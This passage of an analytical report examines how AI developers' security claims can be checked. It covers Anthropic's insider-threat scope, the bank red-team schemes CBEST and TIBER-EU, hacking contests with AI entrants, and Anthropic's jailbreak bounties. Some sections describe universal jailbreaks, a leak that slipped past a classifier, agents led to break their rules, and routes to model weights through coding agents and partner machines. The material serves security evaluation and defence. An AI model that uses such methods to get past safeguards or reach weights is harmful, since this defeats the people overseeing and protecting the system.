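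A validator cannot decide how much risk is acceptable. Even if everyone agreed with Habryka's guess of a 6% chance that a cloud provider would consider a theft worthwhile, Anthropic would still have to weigh the harm from a large American company obtaining Claude against the cost of special hardware or of leaving some data centres. Karnofsky thought the added danger was small at that stage of AI development. Habryka didn't think the choice was especially reckless either, and said that not trying to stop major American competitors could be "a fine call", but he wanted Anthropic to state in its policy that it wasn't trying to stop them.

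Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but a validator can still check whether the directors understood what they were accepting. A director who read that the May 14 change excluded "sophisticated insiders" might have pictured a few dozen senior engineers, as Habryka's acquaintances did, rather than the staff of three other companies.

### The scope in the 2026 Risk Reports

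In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the definition of sophisticated insiders almost word for word in its Risk Report. The appendix on weight security still did not say whether an insider could work for a partner. Corporate espionage remained in scope.

But the stated reason for the exclusions had changed. In version 2.2, Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected tests to confirm that its models would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. It left out sophisticated insiders on the grounds that they did not significantly affect the risk. In February it said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic had gone from treating the protection as unnecessary to saying it did not yet have it. A validator who records the reason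 for each exclusion would notice the change and ask whether anyone still believes the original reason.

The August report went further, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could protect its weights against these attackers, and gave three reasons why the problem was getting harder:

- The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security is at different stages of maturity.
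- AI capabilities are improving faster than defences, so attackers are becoming more sophisticated.
- As Anthropic closes other ways to use or copy its models without safeguards, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The first reason lends some support to Habryka's worry about partners. Anthropic acknowledged that the safety of the weights depends partly on companies it does not control, but it did not say which providers were weaker or whether any fell short of ASL-3.

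Both reports list the same ten controls, including two-party approval, limits on outbound data and hourly logins for privileged accounts. None of them, as described, restricts who can physically reach a machine in a partner's data centre. The public version of the February report marks redacted text beside one of the ten controls. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats about six controls without saying which. Readers of the public version cannot tell whether the company found more weaknesses or described known ones more candidly.

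## CBEST and TIBER-EU: red-team tests based on independent threat intelligence

A company that hires its own red team can have it simulate an attacker the company expects to beat. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union limit that choice for banks through CBEST and TIBER-EU. An outside provider studies who is likely to attack the bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems without its defenders' knowledge, and a public authority oversees the exercise.

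The British scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* sets out its rules. The European Central Bank (ECB) launched TIBER-EU in 2018, and the current version is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). Regulators call the method threat-led penetration testing, though it is a form of security red-teaming.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the banks that matter most to the financial system to undergo such a test at least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), DORA and the technical rules that followed in June 2025 determine what a test must achieve, while TIBER-EU offers non-binding guidance on how to carry it out. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that British regulators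 select firms as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and that a firm can also ask for a test.

### Who knows about the test

Only a small control team and a few top managers at the bank know that a test is under way. The defenders, including those who work for the bank's suppliers, must not know. The control team includes people senior enough to hear about any alarm the defenders raise, so they can stop a false emergency before someone calls the police. Documents refer to the bank by a code name.

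Under TIBER-EU, a test manager from the authority approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and receives weekly updates during the attack. The ECB strongly encourages authorities to keep the people who run a test separate from those who supervise the bank, but British supervisors can follow a CBEST test from start to finish. A bank may be more candid if its supervisors aren't involved, though it will find it harder to mislead them about what it has fixed if they have watched the test.

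| Phase | CBEST, typical length | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack | 14 weeks, including planning | 2 to 3 weeks of planning, then at least 12 weeks of testing |
| Closure | 4 weeks | Up to 18 weeks, plus the authority's time to review the reports |

In practice, a CBEST takes 9 to 12 months on average.

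### Choosing the targets

Under TIBER-EU, the bank begins by listing its critical or important functions, meaning those whose disruption would seriously harm its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. It must explain why it leaves any of them out, and its board should approve the list. In Britain, the regulator proposes the services to test and the bank identifies the systems behind them.

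For each system, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective that the testers try to reach. In a payment system, a flag might be the ability to change the recipient of a transfer. The testers may use any part of the bank's network to reach the flag, including a forgotten server that supports no critical function, which an ordinary penetration test might exclude.

### Why a separate provider writes the intelligence report

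The threat intelligence provider first looks at the bank as an attacker would, searching for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, employees' posts that reveal useful details and, where relevant, ways into the buildings. It then profiles the groups most likely to attack and describes how they would do it.

TIBER-EU requires at least three scenarios based on this work. Together, these must threaten the confidentiality of information, the integrity of data and the availability of a service. One may be an attack that nobody has yet seen. The Bank of England wants every CBEST test to include a discussion of malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers.

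Testers who choose their own scenarios may prefer the techniques they know best, and a company's staff may prefer attacks they have prepared for. A separate threat intelligence provider makes it harder for either group to act on these preferences, because the testers have to base their plan on a report that somebody else wrote. TIBER-EU requires an external intelligence provider even when the bank uses its own testers.

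The provider is still not fully independent. The bank hires it, pays it and gives it the bank's own assessment of the threats. The control team's leader also selects the final scenarios. The British and European guides describe separate roles and reports, but they do not explicitly require two unrelated companies to fill those roles. The test's independence therefore depends heavily on the authority, which can object if the bank picks the three easiest scenarios.

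### The attack

The testers have to get into the bank's systems, move through them and reach the flags. They may deceive employees within agreed limits, but they may not bribe, blackmail or threaten them. They log every action. The control team can halt the test at any time if it might damage a system.

Real attackers can spend many months preparing and can break the law. To make up for this, if the authority agrees, the control team can give testers who are stuck a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network. The leg-up should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time. The control team should not hand over a flag or switch off a security control.

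If testers reach the payment system after a leg-up, such as an account the bank gave them, they have shown that the bank's inner defences failed, but not that an attacker could have got through the outer ones. The final report must therefore list every leg-up.

If the defenders catch the testers, the control team can propose a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, attackers and defenders can finish the test together, and that time counts towards the 12-week minimum. Twelve weeks of testing may therefore include some weeks when the defenders knew about the test.

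### Replay, repairs and attestation

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders then write their own, matching each step of the attack to whatever they noticed at the time.

Both sides then replay the attack together. Suppose the testers copied a customer database and nobody reacted. The bank's systems may not have recorded the copying, may have recorded it without raising an alert, or may have raised an alert that nobody read. Each fault needs a different repair, and the testers alone could not tell which one had occurred. In a further exercise, the two sides discuss or try out attacks that the testers had no time for.

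CBEST testers interview the defenders and assess how well they detect and respond to attacks, instead of holding a formal replay. The testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time.

The bank then writes a remediation plan. Under TIBER-EU, it must identify the root cause of each weakness, who will fix it and by when, and the risk of not fixing it. British supervisors track the repairs for six to twelve months or longer.

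A TIBER-EU test ends with the authority attesting that the bank conducted the test properly, not that its security is good. Neither scheme has a pass mark, so a bank could receive its attestation even if the testers captured every flag. The attestation states which in-scope functions went untested, whether the testers were the bank's own employees, and how many days the attack lasted. The ECB can refuse to issue it if, for example, the defenders found out about the test in advance.

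### Who may carry out the test

For CBEST, the Bank of England accredits the companies that supply threat intelligence and testers. These companies must belong to CREST, an industry body with an enforceable code of conduct, and employ people who have passed its examinations. CREST has separate certificates for threat intelligence managers, managers of simulated attacks, and the specialists who carry out the attacks. Certified staff sign off all the main work.

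The testers must also tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank is manipulating the test, whereas a red team that works only for the company it tests has no outside body to report to. The Bank of England's examples of manipulation include leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, warning the defenders, altering the final report, and pressing the testers for a favourable result.

TIBER-EU allows a bank's own employees to act as testers only in exceptional cases, and only if these conditions are met:

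- The authority's test manager approves them in advance.
- The team has a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the bank or its group's technology company for the past 12 months.
- None of them would help to defend the bank during an incident.
- The bank did not use internal testers in both of its two previous tests.

The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, are not allowed to use internal testers. The main objection to internal testers is that they already know what the bank's monitoring can detect, which an outside attacker would have to discover. Where internal testers are allowed, the ECB recommends that an experienced outsider at least join them to manage the testing.

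### What the 2025 tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run financial infrastructure. Weaknesses recurred in five areas:

- **Systems:** computers without the latest security updates or with inconsistent settings, and sensitive data without strong encryption
- **Access:** weak or badly stored passwords, and accounts with more rights than their users needed
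- **Detection:** poorly adjusted alerts, and network monitoring that attackers could evade
- **Networks:** too little separation around critical systems, or between development systems and those that serve customers
- **Staff:** employees who fell for deceptive messages or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little to check who was calling

The testers recorded 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as obtaining a password, so a single break-in can involve several. The Bank of England does not report how many attempts failed or how many firms had each weakness.

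Highly capable state groups were among the attackers the testers imitated most often, yet most of the weaknesses on the list are basic. This matters as much to an AI developer worried about states as it does to a bank, because an advanced attacker doesn't need an advanced method if it can find a password in a shared folder.

The firms also scored above their targets in all four areas of an assessment of their threat intelligence work, in which they rated themselves and the intelligence provider then challenged the ratings. A company can evidently know a lot about its likely attackers and still have trouble detecting an attack.

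A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called these tests "limited point in time assessments" and argued that they should supplement a firm's own continuous testing. The ECB likewise describes its tests as snapshots. A bank that goes three years between tests may have replaced half its systems by the next one.

### An intruder that nobody noticed

A secret test can show how well an organisation detects attacks. In early 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacked a civilian federal agency without warning the agency's defenders, in a type of exercise CISA calls SilentShield. CISA described the results in July 2024 without naming the agency.

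The red team got in through a server that lacked an available security update and, separately, by deceiving staff. It gained full control of the agency's main Windows network, then entered a partner organisation's systems. The defenders did not detect it during the first phase. In the second phase, the red team worked with them to find out why.

CISA found that the agency did not collect and analyse its logs effectively. Its technical teams worked apart from one another, and bureaucratic procedures slowed the defenders. They also relied too heavily on known signs of earlier attacks, which a careful intruder can avoid.

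An auditor could have found the missing update by comparing the server's software with a list of current versions, and could have confirmed that the agency was running monitoring software. But those checks would not have shown whether anyone would notice an intruder who behaved differently from the last one. CISA's account covers only one agency, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

### Whether AI developers undergo such tests

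CBEST and DORA's testing requirement both apply to financial firms. A test can extend to a bank's technology suppliers, so an AI developer might take part if its model supported a critical banking function. Even then, the flags would concern the bank's services rather than the model's weights.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had used outside red-teamers to simulate attacks. It did not describe a separate intelligence provider or an authority that approved the scope, so its account is not enough to show that it has undergone a test of this kind. If other developers have not reported such a test, that is little evidence either way, because these tests are secret and the authorities publish their findings without names.

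### What would carry over

An AI developer could use most of this method. The obvious critical function is protecting the model weights, and the flag could be a decoy file of the same size, stored under the same protections. If a limit on outbound data made the copying take 23 days, testers who reached the file by the end of the eighth week could still finish within the 12-week minimum, unless someone noticed. The exercise would test both the limit and whether staff can detect and stop the copying in the time it gives them.

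TIBER-EU requires a scenario that threatens integrity, which would add a test of tampering. For example, the testers could try to alter a harmless test model just before the developer deploys it.

An outside intelligence provider might also identify attackers missing from the developer's threat model, such as a technician at a cloud partner. If the partner consents, the testers could then start beside one of the partner's machines as a leg-up. TIBER-EU allows physical intrusion with formal consent, but the Bank of England warns that physical attacks may be outside the scope of a CBEST test.

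Testing detection may be the most valuable part of these exercises. When contractors obtained an API key and used it to run Anthropic's models without permission, the company learned of it from an outsider. A red team could have tried this first and timed how long Anthropic took to notice.

### What would not carry over

No authority supervises AI developers as the ECB supervises large banks. A developer could copy every phase of the test and still drop an awkward scenario, because nobody could refuse the scope, hear the testers' complaints or follow up on the repairs. The ECB designed TIBER-EU so that authorities can apply it outside finance, but a government would first have to decide which authority should do so. Developers may also come under supervision indirectly, through the British regime for "critical third parties", which are suppliers on which the financial sector depends. The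 Prudential Regulation Authority (2026), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, said in its annual report that it expected the first of these to be designated later in 2026.

There are also few leading AI developers. The Bank of England can publish what went wrong in 13 tests because readers cannot tell which firm had which weakness. If an authority tested four AI companies, a sentence about one badly protected training cluster might identify its owner. The authority would therefore have to publish less, and other developers would learn less from the tests.

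The timing would need to change as well. At the current pace of releases, a three-year interval would span about ten major AI models.

Even a long test is much weaker than an attack by the most capable groups. A twelve-week test is roughly comparable to the attack in RAND's definition of SL3, but SL4 assumes an attack by 100 specialists working for a year. Leg-ups can save the testers time, but they cannot supply the unknown software flaws that a team of that size might discover. If the testers failed to reach the weights, the developer would have some evidence that it meets SL3 but very little that it meets SL4.

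The testers would become a risk, because by the end they would know a working route to the weights, or at least which routes came close. Under TIBER-EU, testers' contracts must require security at least as strict as the bank's and set rules for destroying data, and after the test they remove any backdoors they planted. But they would still remember what they learned, and a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit or hack one of them than to attack the developer directly.

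The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change providers between tests, because new testers bring different methods. This recommendation is harder for an AI developer to follow, because each change would also increase the number of people who know how to reach the weights. The developer could reduce that risk by closing the routes that one team found before it hires the next.

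## Pwn2Own and DEF CON: hacking contests as tests and credentials

The Bank of England judges testers partly by their CREST examinations. Anthropic's 2024 audit clause instead asked for red-teamers who had earned recognition in hacking contests, without naming any. Two of the most respected contests are DEF CON's capture-the-flag and Pwn2Own, which test different skills. AI systems now do much of the work in many smaller contests that used to reveal human talent.

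### Prepared targets and real products

In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, organisers hide pieces of text called flags in deliberately vulnerable software. In the Jeopardy format, teams solve separate puzzles, such as breaking a faulty cipher, and submit each flag for points. In the attack-and-defence format, every team runs a copy of the same vulnerable programs, and teams steal flags from one another's copies while repairing their own (Debono, 2026, *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*). Their score also depends on keeping the programs running, so a team that switches off a vulnerable one loses points.

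DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, has run a capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contest since 1996. In 2025, 12 of more than 2,300 teams qualified for its three-day attack-and-defence final, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight* (2025). Georgia Tech reported that tasks in the 2026 final included protecting Netscape Navigator, a web browser from 1994, and working with a computer design made for the contest.

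Pwn2Own entrants attack widely used products with no planted flaws. The security company Trend Micro runs the contest through its bug-buying programme, the Zero Day Initiative (Trend Micro, 2026). Entrants usually arrive with a finished attack and have a fixed time on stage to make it work. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists prizes ranging from $5,000 for a fourth-round attack on Red Hat Linux to $200,000 for one on VMware ESXi, which runs many virtual computers on one machine. If the vendor or an earlier entrant already knew of the flaw, the organisers record a "collision" and usually pay less.

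### A credential for one part of the job

Contest results are hard to fake, because the judges see whether an attack works. A strong player can study an unfamiliar program and find a way to break it within hours or days. A red team needs this skill when known weaknesses don't get it into a system. The skill also seems to carry over to real software. Theori, a security company that the American defence research agency DARPA credits with eight wins at DEF CON's CTF finals, came third in DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) recounts that the finalists' automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws in large open-source programs, and 18 that nobody had planted.

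Much of a red team's work differs from a hacking contest, though. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) compares capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) with professional penetration tests. A CTF puzzle has one goal and a solution that its author intended, and the platform confirms a correct flag at once. A tester searches a huge system for an unknown number of faults, has to decide whether each one matters to the business, and spends much of the job writing reports. A tester who attacks the wrong system can also do serious damage, while a player who breaks the rules risks disqualification.

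Neither contest tests whether someone can talk a helpdesk into resetting a password, get into a data centre or stay hidden for weeks. These gaps matter because CISA's red team got into the federal agency partly by deceiving staff.

Success in a contest is also little evidence that a tester will keep findings confidential. CTF players usually publish their solutions so that others can learn from them. Security Boulevard's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that some researchers who could not register for the contest published their findings. An AI developer could not accept such disclosure from a tester who had found a route to its model weights.

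It can also be hard to tell who deserves credit for a team's win. Blue Water, which won at DEF CON in 2026, drew its members from six teams. One of them built a service that searched recorded network traffic for flags that rivals had stolen, since teams could earn back some of the lost points that way. This work is useful, but closer to defence than to breaking in. Pwn2Own's organisers credit each attack to a named person or team, so an employer can more easily check what a candidate did.

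A company can therefore reasonably ask for contest results from the specialists who will develop new attacks. For the person leading the team, references from earlier clients and a CREST certificate in managing simulated attacks are better evidence.

### AI software at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own added an AI category in 2025, with six targets that store data for AI applications or help to run models. Trend Micro explained that entrants had to make the target run code of their choice, so tricking a model with a prompt was not enough. Entrants made twelve attempts on four of the targets. AI attacks earned $140,000 of the $1,078,750 awarded at the contest, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025).

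*Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports that the first AI prize was $20,000 for an attack on Chroma, a database that AI applications search for relevant text. An attack on Redis, another database, earned $40,000. Entrants also hacked two NVIDIA products: Triton, which runs models and answers requests to them, and the Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to NVIDIA's chips. Nobody attacked the other two targets, Ollama and pgvector.

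In 2026, entrants could choose from 13 AI targets, including coding agents, which write and run code for a programmer. The table combines results from the first and third days and counts an attack as a win if every flaw in it was new. Entrants also hacked Cursor, another coding tool, on the second day.

| Target | What it does | Results | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Coding agent | 2 wins, 1 collision, 1 failure | $70,000 |
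| Anthropic Claude Code | Coding agent | 3 collisions | $60,000 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Gives isolated programs access to chips | 1 win, 1 failure | $50,000 |
| LiteLLM | Connects software to many AI models | 1 win, 1 collision | $48,000 |
| LM Studio | Runs models on a personal computer | 1 win | $40,000 |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | Helps to train and convert large models | 3 wins | $40,000 |
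| Chroma | Database for AI applications | 1 win | $20,000 |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Cloud database | 1 failure | None |

Fourteen of these 17 attempts worked, earning $328,000, more than twice the AI total for the whole 2025 contest. But the success rate makes the products look easier to break than they are, because entrants usually bring an attack that has already worked in their own tests. A product that nobody chose to attack is also not necessarily safe.

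These flaws matter to AI developers because the affected software can run close to the model weights. An attacker who takes over a coding agent may gain the access of the engineer using it, which might include permission to request the weights. A flaw in the Container Toolkit could let a program escape its isolation and reach other programs on the same machine, such as a model serving customers. However, the contest does not reproduce a developer's network, where further controls might contain the attack. The results also don't show which of these products OpenAI or Anthropic run near their weights.

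Two attacks on LiteLLM show why one kind of protection is not enough. Companies could have avoided the malware planted in its package in March 2026 by staying on an older version. In May, a contestant broke LiteLLM by combining three flaws in the product itself, and an older version may not protect against those.

All three attacks on Claude Code worked, although none relied on a new flaw. Anthropic already knew about the flaw in the first attack, and the flaw in the second had already appeared in an earlier attempt. This shows that several people can find the same flaw independently, so a developer should not assume that an unrepaired flaw will stay secret. It is not enough evidence to show that Anthropic was slow to make repairs. An auditor could ask how many days a developer usually takes to repair a reported flaw, and what protects the company in the meantime.

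### AI systems on the scoreboard

In early 2025, AI systems' results in hacking contests depended heavily on the challenges. Anthropic reported that Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in a March contest between AI systems and people, but none at PlaidCTF in April. At DEF CON's final that August, a Blue Water player's AI tool solved a challenge, and the player didn't notice until a judge announced the win. DEF CON called this an "exciting novelty" and expected it to be normal in 2026.

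It was already normal at easier contests by the spring. At BSidesSF in San Francisco, 16 of 688 teams solved all 52 challenges, and Include Security found that the top ten teams had fully automated the work. A year earlier, only the winning team had come close to solving everything. One of the firm's testers, who placed fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same effort without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. The winning team ran several models on each puzzle at once and used another model to pass useful discoveries between them.

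Strong human teams still beat AI entrants in other contests. In the 2026 final of a US college network-defence contest, a team of up to 32 Anthropic agents finished seventh of 11 against teams of eight students (The New York Times, *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown*, 2026). An AI entrant placed 18th in the general division at South Korea's Codegate final in July (유, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, 2026). In a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team (Pogorelec, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 2026).

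These results are already old, because much stronger models came out in the autumn. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A cyber range is a simulated network, so it resembles a red team's target more closely than a puzzle does.

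Bug-bounty rankings come closer still, because the flaws are in real products. The start-up XBOW announced in June 2025 that its automated tester had reached first place on the American leaderboard of HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform. A high rank can come from many modest findings as well as a few difficult ones. Shapira describes a benchmark, BountyBench, based on 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties. The top score for finding flaws unaided was only 12.5%, but when agents were told about a flaw, the top scores were 67.5% for exploiting it and 90% for repairing it. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap suggests that contests with a known target may overstate what AI systems can do.

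### How organisers have changed the rules

Some organisers now ban AI. The Swiss contest LakeCTF forbids all generative AI, including automatic code completion, in *The no-LLM policy*, and holds its final in person, where a ban is easier to enforce. UMassCTF created an "Old Fashioned" division, and Hackfest in Quebec kept separate scoreboards for teams with and without AI (dax, 2026, *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*). By contrast, OWASP's *The Fine Print* encourages entrants in a 2026 DEF CON contest to find and repair flaws with AI tools.

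Online bans are hard to enforce. In the essay *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a player whose international team regularly placed in the top ten complains that people ignore the bans. Harder puzzles are only a temporary solution, because a new model may solve them before the contest starts.

Debono proposes replacing the single flag with a score that depends on how well each team does against the others. He tried this with a shooting game in which teams had to work out how the software communicated and then write bots to win matches. He found that the scores reflected each team's effort well, but he did not know how to adapt the idea to web security or cryptography. His firm, OtterSec, has offered $100,000 to fund such experiments.

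### Whether placings still identify experts

An employer now has to ask when a contest took place and what its rules were. A high placing from before late 2025 is still reasonable evidence of the person's own skill at the time, but one from an open online contest in 2026 may mostly reflect good automation and a large budget for running models. *The CTF scene is dead* argues that such a placing is not a good measure even of skill with AI, because anyone can download most of the necessary tools.

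In-person contests with an enforced ban on AI are better evidence of human ability. So are the hardest finals, where AI systems still failed some challenges in the spring. However, players usually qualify for these finals through easier online rounds that AI agents may be able to win. At Pwn2Own, a new flaw in a real product is valuable even if AI found it, but the prize no longer proves that the entrant could have found it without AI. A developer could ask candidates to explain their winning attack and adapt it to a changed target. It could let them use AI for this, since they would have it at work.

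An expert red team now needs frontier models, mainly because attackers have them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) retested challenges from an earlier RAND study in which people with AI tools had almost never solved the harder ones. With little guidance, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour. A test by ten professionals without AI, roughly the team in RAND's SL3, may therefore understate what ten criminals with AI can do.

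Experts are still needed alongside the models. In another Hack The Box contest that Shapira describes, the best teams with AI solved 27% of the challenges, against 16% for the best without it. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the difference may partly reflect which teams chose it. Across all teams, those with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of the others, but the ratio fell to 1.7 among the top 5%. Some weaker teams were slower with AI because they kept following an agent that was stuck, while skilled players could tell when this happened.

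Using a model also creates a security problem for the red team. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company may receive a detailed account of the developer's weaknesses. If the team uses the developer's own model, the staff who monitor it may discover a test meant to be secret.

The team must also limit what an agent can do without approval. At BSidesSF, Include Security's tester let Claude Code run commands without approval, which was acceptable on an isolated virtual machine. On a developer's live network, the same setting could let an agent damage a training run or attack a cloud partner that had not agreed to the test.

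## Anthropic's jailbreak bounties and its automated red team

Anthropic also runs its own contests in which outsiders try to jailbreak its models. In October 2026 it reported that an automated system had outperformed the outsiders. These contests test safeguards against misuse, so a contest without a winner doesn't show that the model weights are safe from theft.

Companies sometimes treat protection against misuse and security of the model weights together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of safety goals, includes both bug bounties and security controls among the key elements of the company's protections. Anthropic expects these measures together to withstand misuse and to protect the weights from most thieves. A jailbreak bounty can help only against misuse, but Anthropic's separate bounty for software vulnerabilities could also help protect the weights. A reader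 who finds "bug bounty" in a developer's account of its security should therefore check what the bounty covers.

### The first bounty

Anthropic calls its blocking classifiers Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a written set of rules, or constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first bounty on a prototype. Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and encountered the classifiers at least three times.

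The entrants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues chose this target because an amateur weapon-maker would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. The contest had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Entrants could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions their jailbreak got the model to answer.

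To grade entrants' answers, Anthropic collected responses from a model without safeguards and listed the main information in them. Another model then scored each answer against that list. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a typical response from the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, entrants could learn which of their answers had passed and then try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

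None of the 113 reports covered all ten questions, although nine covered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report covered more than five, and the best entrant's reports together covered six. Only four reports covered the hardest question, while more than 30 covered the easiest, so an organiser's choice of questions can decide whether a contest has a winner.

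The prototype was easier to defend than a commercial product would be, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues later built classifiers that refused far less and did well in automated tests, but the bounty's entrants never attacked those.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let entrants receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the deployment and not to the classifiers, which is reasonable for judging the classifiers' design, but an attacker could exploit either kind of failure. A bounty can reveal such errors only on the route its entrants use, so it would have missed the contractor platforms where, The Next Web reported, the classifiers did not run at all.

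### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration version. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak.

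Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that HackerOne calls "borderline-universal", and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, more than the two advertised prizes.

The borderline case shows that calling a jailbreak "universal" involves judgement, and the definition has varied. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets answers to a set number of questions. Sharma and colleagues wrote of the "vast majority" of questions in a field, and a later safeguards plan from Anthropic refers only to the majority. A jailbreak that gets answers to six questions out of ten would meet the plan's definition but probably not that of Sharma and colleagues. A company that reports "no universal jailbreaks" should therefore say how many questions an entrant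 had to get answered, and in how much detail.

### When nobody wins

The sampling arithmetic that auditors use gives a rough idea of what the first bounty could support. If each of the 183 active entrants had an independent 1.6% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, all of them would still fail about 5% of the time. Their failure therefore supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 16 in 1,000 such people would succeed under the same conditions. A popular model has many more than 1,000 users, so even a rate below that limit could mean many successful jailbreaks.

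In the public challenge, one team among 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. If one in 339 is the true rate, a group of 183 would have about a 58% chance of finding none. So the two results would be compatible even if Anthropic had used identical classifiers in both contests.

The calculation also assumes that real attackers resemble the entrants, and they may differ in at least four ways:

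- **Skill.** Anthropic selected entrants partly for their experience and their ethical judgement. The second criterion is sensible, but it makes the group less like the people the safeguards have to stop.
- **Effort.** Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours of work, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warned that the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on what entrants reported. That is about 26 hours per active entrant. A determined attacker could spend that in a week.
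- **Access.** Entrants received a description of the system and some feedback. Most attackers would have less, but a former employee might know more.
- **Incentive.** The total payout of $95,000 comes to about $20 per estimated hour. Entrants also had no financial reason to continue once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded one, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledged.

A larger prize attracts better entrants and keeps them working longer, so an unclaimed $1 million prize would be stronger evidence of robustness than an unclaimed $15,000 prize, but neither would prove that a system is robust. In its post *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic noted that attacks of this general kind had been known for more than ten years and that it knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

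A failed attack is also weak evidence of how attackers with different access would fare. Anthropic gave several early versions of the classifiers to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the two governments' red-teamers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after the models' release. They may have succeeded because of their skill, their early access or both.

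*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, January 2026) presented a newer generation of classifiers. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, but no attack produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions, so the contest again had no winner. Later that year, a different kind of attacker got much further against Anthropic's production classifiers.

Contests run by other organisations can also compare developers. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a contest in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by gaining unauthorised access to data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker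 who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The automated system against the bounty hunters

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks with its own methods as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the company might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than a bounty can simulate, including state-backed teams. The company had "moderate confidence" of meeting the deadline.

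Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6. It compared the automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. Anthropic tested the system on the same eight questions the human entrants had faced, against three generations of the classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

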